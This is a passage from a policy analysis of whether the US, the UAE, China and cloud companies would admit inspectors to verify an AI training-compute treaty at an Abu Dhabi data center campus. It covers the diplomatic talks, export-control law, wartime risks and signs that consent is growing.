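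Customer data is a problem mainly when inspectors re-run work. The facility doing this could report only the result and then delete the data, as in the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. Some customers, such as a hospital or the Emirati armed forces, might still refuse. If their work were left out of the sample, someone could hide a forbidden run in it. The operator could instead put these customers in a separate hall with the 128-chip groups and slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Inspectors would check the chips and cables there without seeing the work.

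American officials would also worry about what Chinese engineers learned by walking around, such as how the operator connects and cools a very large cluster. China would have similar concerns about American visitors, who might trace smuggled chips through their serial numbers or learn how often Huawei chips fail. Either side might pass on a building's exact layout for use in a military attack, a serious worry in a country where Iranian strikes have already damaged data centers.

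The operator could use hashes to limit how many serial numbers the inspectors see. Before a visit, it would give them a hash for each of the 7,000 racks, made from that rack's serial numbers and a secret random string. After the draw, it would reveal the serial numbers and strings for only the 290 chosen racks. The inspectors could confirm that these matched the original hashes without seeing the serial numbers of the other 6,710 racks.

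The rules should also prevent monitoring devices from being used as weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For a first agreement, installing only devices that observe would be simpler. Washington would more easily accept a Chinese meter that could not switch off an American company's chips, and Beijing would have the same reason to prefer such meters in its own data centers.

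## Would Washington, Abu Dhabi and Beijing admit inspectors?

Even an inspector carrying only a power meter would need permission from the American and Emirati governments and the companies on site to enter the Abu Dhabi campus. Beijing would have to decide whether to send inspectors and whether to admit American ones in return. None of these governments or companies has publicly offered to admit inspectors. But the United States and China have begun to talk about AI, and an offer would most likely come out of those talks.

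### What the two governments have agreed

In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks before President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but the Chinese announcement did not describe their scope.

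Chinese and US negotiators held a first round of AI talks in September, alongside trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as candid and constructive. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments made the dialogue regular and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange by November but did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what notice each side would have to give. For example, outsiders cannot tell whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

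On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump came home saying they would create "joint guardrails", but neither he nor his officials explained what these would be or when negotiations would start, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent described a more specific agreement on military decisions, but the governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

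The Chinese account was more cautious. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit on 14–15 December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. As early as July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) described American officials cutting back the summit's agenda. Any AI result is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents' meeting. Trade could easily fill that meeting, because the countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January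 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

None of these reports mentions inspections or any way of verifying a limit, and the two governments have not agreed on a limit to verify. Less ambitious agreements also take time. After the September visit, Beijing announced that the two militaries were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they were still negotiating it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

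### Exchanging test methods

A government could take part in Bessent's exchange of testing methods without revealing anything about its own conduct, so the exchange would not necessarily be a step toward inspection. American scientists could explain how they test whether a model can break into a bank's network, including the tasks they set and what they count as success. Chinese scientists could then run the same test on their own models and keep every result secret. Both governments would have done what they promised, but neither would know what the other's models could do or how much computation had gone into them.

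The exchange could still help develop the people and habits that inspection needs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that can both evaluate advanced models and make commitments about them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models but no power to regulate them. The White House pushed out the center's new head in April after four days. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. China also lacks an agency with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models. Each government would have to decide whom to send before inspections could begin.

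American and Chinese teams could practice testing models without entering a data center. Chinese companies publish models that anybody can download, so both teams could test the same one and compare their scores, much as nuclear scientists compared their measurements in 1988. If one team found that the model completed 30 percent of the hacking tasks and the other found 60 percent, they would know that their methods differed before a real dispute depended on them. But these tests would measure only what a model can do, so a treaty that limited total FLOP would need different instruments.

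### Washington and its lead

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A parallel rule covers disclosures outside the United States, so a company in Abu Dhabi that admitted Chinese inspectors would have to consider what they might learn.

Reading serial numbers off a rack probably reveals no controlled technology. Studying a chip's design documents might, and the company would then need a license. So the law would probably allow the simplest check, counting chips, more easily than the examination China would want before it trusted a chip's signed reports. BIS, the export control office, could license the inspectors or exempt them, but its recent practice suggests it would not. Asia Society describes an order under the export regulations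 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

Congress could make it harder to admit inspectors. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors unless the agency certifies that the visit poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he considered a threat to national security. A similar clause for an AI treaty would let Washington keep inspectors out of the sites Beijing most wanted to see.

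Spying is a reasonable worry, and in late 2026 it is also the subject of a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said before he resigned that its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised. A declared, escorted inspector could learn much less than a trusted insider, but an American politician who voted to admit Chinese engineers to a data center full of Nvidia's newest chips would have to explain that difference to voters.

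The larger obstacle is that the administration does not want a limit. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". Governments admit inspectors in order to bind a rival, so a government that refuses to be bound itself has no reason to admit them.

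But American policy has changed. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called that month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA. If an American government wanted such a pause, it would need to know that China was pausing too, which would make the objections to inspectors seem less important.

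Trump has also cast doubt on the sites themselves. On 20 November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, arguing that China would end up taking them. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he admitted he had not yet told his officials about the plan. Only Congress can impose a tax, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), and the threat contradicts the July 2026 rule that eased chip shipments to American companies in the Emirates. It also conflicts with the plan to turn G42 into an American company, since G42 could then face a penalty for building in the Emirates.

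If Trump carried out the threat, American firms might stop after the first blocks and leave the rest of the campus to G42. Washington would then have less legal control over the chips in Abu Dhabi and would find it harder to promise China access to them.

### Abu Dhabi's choice

The Emirati government would have to admit foreign officials to a country it governs tightly, and perhaps to data halls near its own military computers. A shared verification facility would require a larger concession, because the United States and China would control access and Emirati officials would need permission to enter a building on their own soil.

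Such an arrangement has a precedent in Luxembourg, where Estonia has kept copies of core government databases since 2019, according to EnterpriseAM. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the data center without Estonian approval. People in the business call this a "digital embassy", and Emirati officials have been among the keenest advocates of the idea, though no Gulf state has one yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that accepting sensitive work it can't see is "a big ask" of a host. Abu Dhabi has mostly considered digital embassies as a way to protect its own data abroad, but because it wants other governments to accept this arrangement, it would find it awkward to call the same request an insult to its sovereignty.

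Abu Dhabi's tie to Washington is a tighter constraint. G42's exemption from chip licenses expires in April 2027, and the company would not want Chinese engineers in its server halls while officials decided whether to renew it. G42 has spent years answering American suspicions about China. Just Security mentions its reported ties to Huawei and warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with Beijing. G42 has since divested from Huawei, EnterpriseAM reports, though Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

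These remaining links give Abu Dhabi some reason to want good relations with both powers, and it could gain from hosting inspectors. The UAE has mediated exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine, and helping to verify an AI treaty would give it similar standing, and perhaps an international agency's regional office. It would also have a stronger claim to chips if the treaty restricted who could own them. But Abu Dhabi would need Washington's approval to host, and its decision would probably follow the American one, just as Britain and the other host countries went along with the missile inspections agreed in 1987.

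### What the war has changed

A host that presents itself as neutral should not be fighting alongside one of the parties. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. An American official said this showed the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally, and the US then eased its chip rules. A Chinese negotiator would notice that Abu Dhabi received AI chips after supporting Washington in a war.

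The UAE was not at war with China, and it did not follow Washington automatically. Emirati officials first lobbied against the war and changed their position after Iranian drones struck their country. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Emirates protect their own interests. But those interests now include a supply of American chips, so Beijing would still expect Abu Dhabi to side with the United States in a dispute over an inspection.

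The strikes also raise the question of whether monitoring could work there at all. Iran attacked Amazon's Emirati sites in March, and in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, its missiles hit the company's sites in Bahrain again. Just Security noted that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Bahrain data center had helped supply intelligence to the American military. Iran could make the same claim about almost any American-run site in the Gulf, including one with Chinese inspectors inside.

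In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. A treaty monitor could lose its evidence the same way. Keeping sensor recordings in a sealed box at the site protects the tenants' secrets, but a missile could destroy the only copy. The parties would need to store a duplicate in another country, encrypted so that neither could open it alone.

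They would also need a rule for periods when inspectors had to leave. If inspectors stayed away for four months while the first 200-megawatt block kept running, its 100,000 chips could complete seven forbidden 17-day runs. MIRI's draft treaty would require the operator to switch off chips that nobody can monitor. In the Gulf, that would let Iran shut down a multibillion-dollar American site by frightening the inspectors away. Meters that kept working without staff would be better, provided the parties agreed beforehand how long to rely on them.

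Inspectors can work in a war zone. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, with Russian troops occupying the site. But it accepts the danger because an accident there could spread radiation across borders. Beijing would have to decide whether checking one American campus, near an air base that hosts American troops, justified similar risks. Because China is friendly with Iran, the Emiratis would also worry that a Chinese inspector's floor plan might help Iranian forces target the campus.

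### Beijing and matching access

Chinese leaders talk more readily about controlling AI than about slowing it. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", AI Safety in China reported. This suggests he wants safety measures in place before AI development continues, which would still allow it to move fast afterwards. Beijing does not appear to have proposed a limit on training runs.

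Beijing also suspects that American limits are aimed at China. On 1 December, the commerce ministry called the new American controls on renting overseas computing power an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). Unlike those controls, a treaty ceiling would also bind American companies. But American developers have probably already trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a limit on future runs would leave those models in use. Chinese officials could see the limit as a way to preserve the American lead, unless it also covered further training of existing models.

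If Beijing did want a limit, it would have to open its own data centers to inspectors, and it doesn't seem to have said whether it would. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who insists on reciprocity, also warns against using AI security to justify treating ordinary cloud services as a security matter. Inspecting a commercial Chinese data center would come close to that. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The government could grant that approval, so, as in Washington, the law would be an obstacle only if the leadership wanted it to be.

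American inspectors would also have doubts about going to China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on 30 November, three US agencies warned American businesses about Chinese rules that could penalize them for complying with US export controls and could restrict travel into or out of China. Beijing replied that law-abiding companies had nothing to fear. Inspectors would need written immunity, as arms control inspectors usually have.

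Trading inspections of foreign sites, Abu Dhabi for a Chinese-run data center in Southeast Asia, looks like an easier start, but the November rule on remote access has complicated it. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in that region to train their models, and after February 2027 some of those arrangements may need American licenses that nobody has obtained. A Chinese company would not open such a site unless Washington promised to keep treaty findings out of export cases, a promise it would also have to make for sites inside China.

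### The companies

OpenAI, Microsoft and the other tenants of a campus like Abu Dhabi's would worry about trade secrets. Asia Society reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let the Commerce Department's center test their models. These arrangements are voluntary. When the June executive order encouraged developers to give officials up to 30 days' access before release, many people in the industry were uneasy that the evaluation would be classified, and some feared that even a voluntary review would turn into licensing. The companies would probably object more strongly to a Chinese inspector, even one who saw far less.

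Customer contracts are another difficulty, because cloud companies commonly promise to keep a customer's data confidential unless the law compels disclosure. A treaty inspector's request would not legally compel disclosure until each country had written the treaty into its own law, and an Emirati law might not satisfy an American customer. New contracts could include a clause allowing inspection, which would be much easier to add while most of the campus is unbuilt than after thousands of customers have signed.

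Companies would also want to know who pays if a secret leaks. The 1998 American law on chemical weapons inspections, which lets a company seek compensation from the US government for damage that an international inspector causes, could serve as a model. If an AI treaty contained similar terms, American operators would have less reason to resist inspections, and they could not easily refuse them if Congress made them mandatory.

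The campus therefore depends on fewer independent decisions than the number of parties suggests. If Washington, Abu Dhabi, Beijing and the companies each had an even chance of agreeing and decided independently, they would all agree about 6 percent of the time. If Abu Dhabi and the companies followed Washington, the chance would be 25 percent. The even odds are only illustrative, and the real odds are surely lower in 2026, but a change of mind in Washington or Beijing would matter far more than one anywhere else.

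### Signs that consent is growing

A friendly phrase in a summit statement costs a government very little. These signs would cost more, and anyone could check for them:

- **Published terms for G42.** BIS must act before 6 April 2027 if G42 is to keep its status. If it published the security conditions, Chinese experts could judge them for the first time. A condition admitting any inspector who was neither American nor Emirati would be a bigger change.
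- **A definition of an AI incident.** The warning channel would come closer to verification if the two governments also let the side receiving a warning ask for evidence.
- **Different people in the room.** In 2024, China's delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and its arms control department did not lead the talks. Asia Society regards each government's choice of agency as a sign of how it understands the dialogue. Arms control officials and engineers who measure computing would suggest that the subject had moved beyond general risks.
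- **An American exemption for inspectors.** BIS could write one for foreign staff working under an agreement, as it has for goods used in chemical weapons inspections.
- **A Chinese request to see the Abu Dhabi site.** Even a complaint that China had no access would be informative, because it would show that Beijing thought a visit was worth having.
- **A Chinese site on offer.** Beijing would give the clearest sign by naming a data center inside China that American inspectors could enter, since it would be accepting the same exposure that it asked of Washington.
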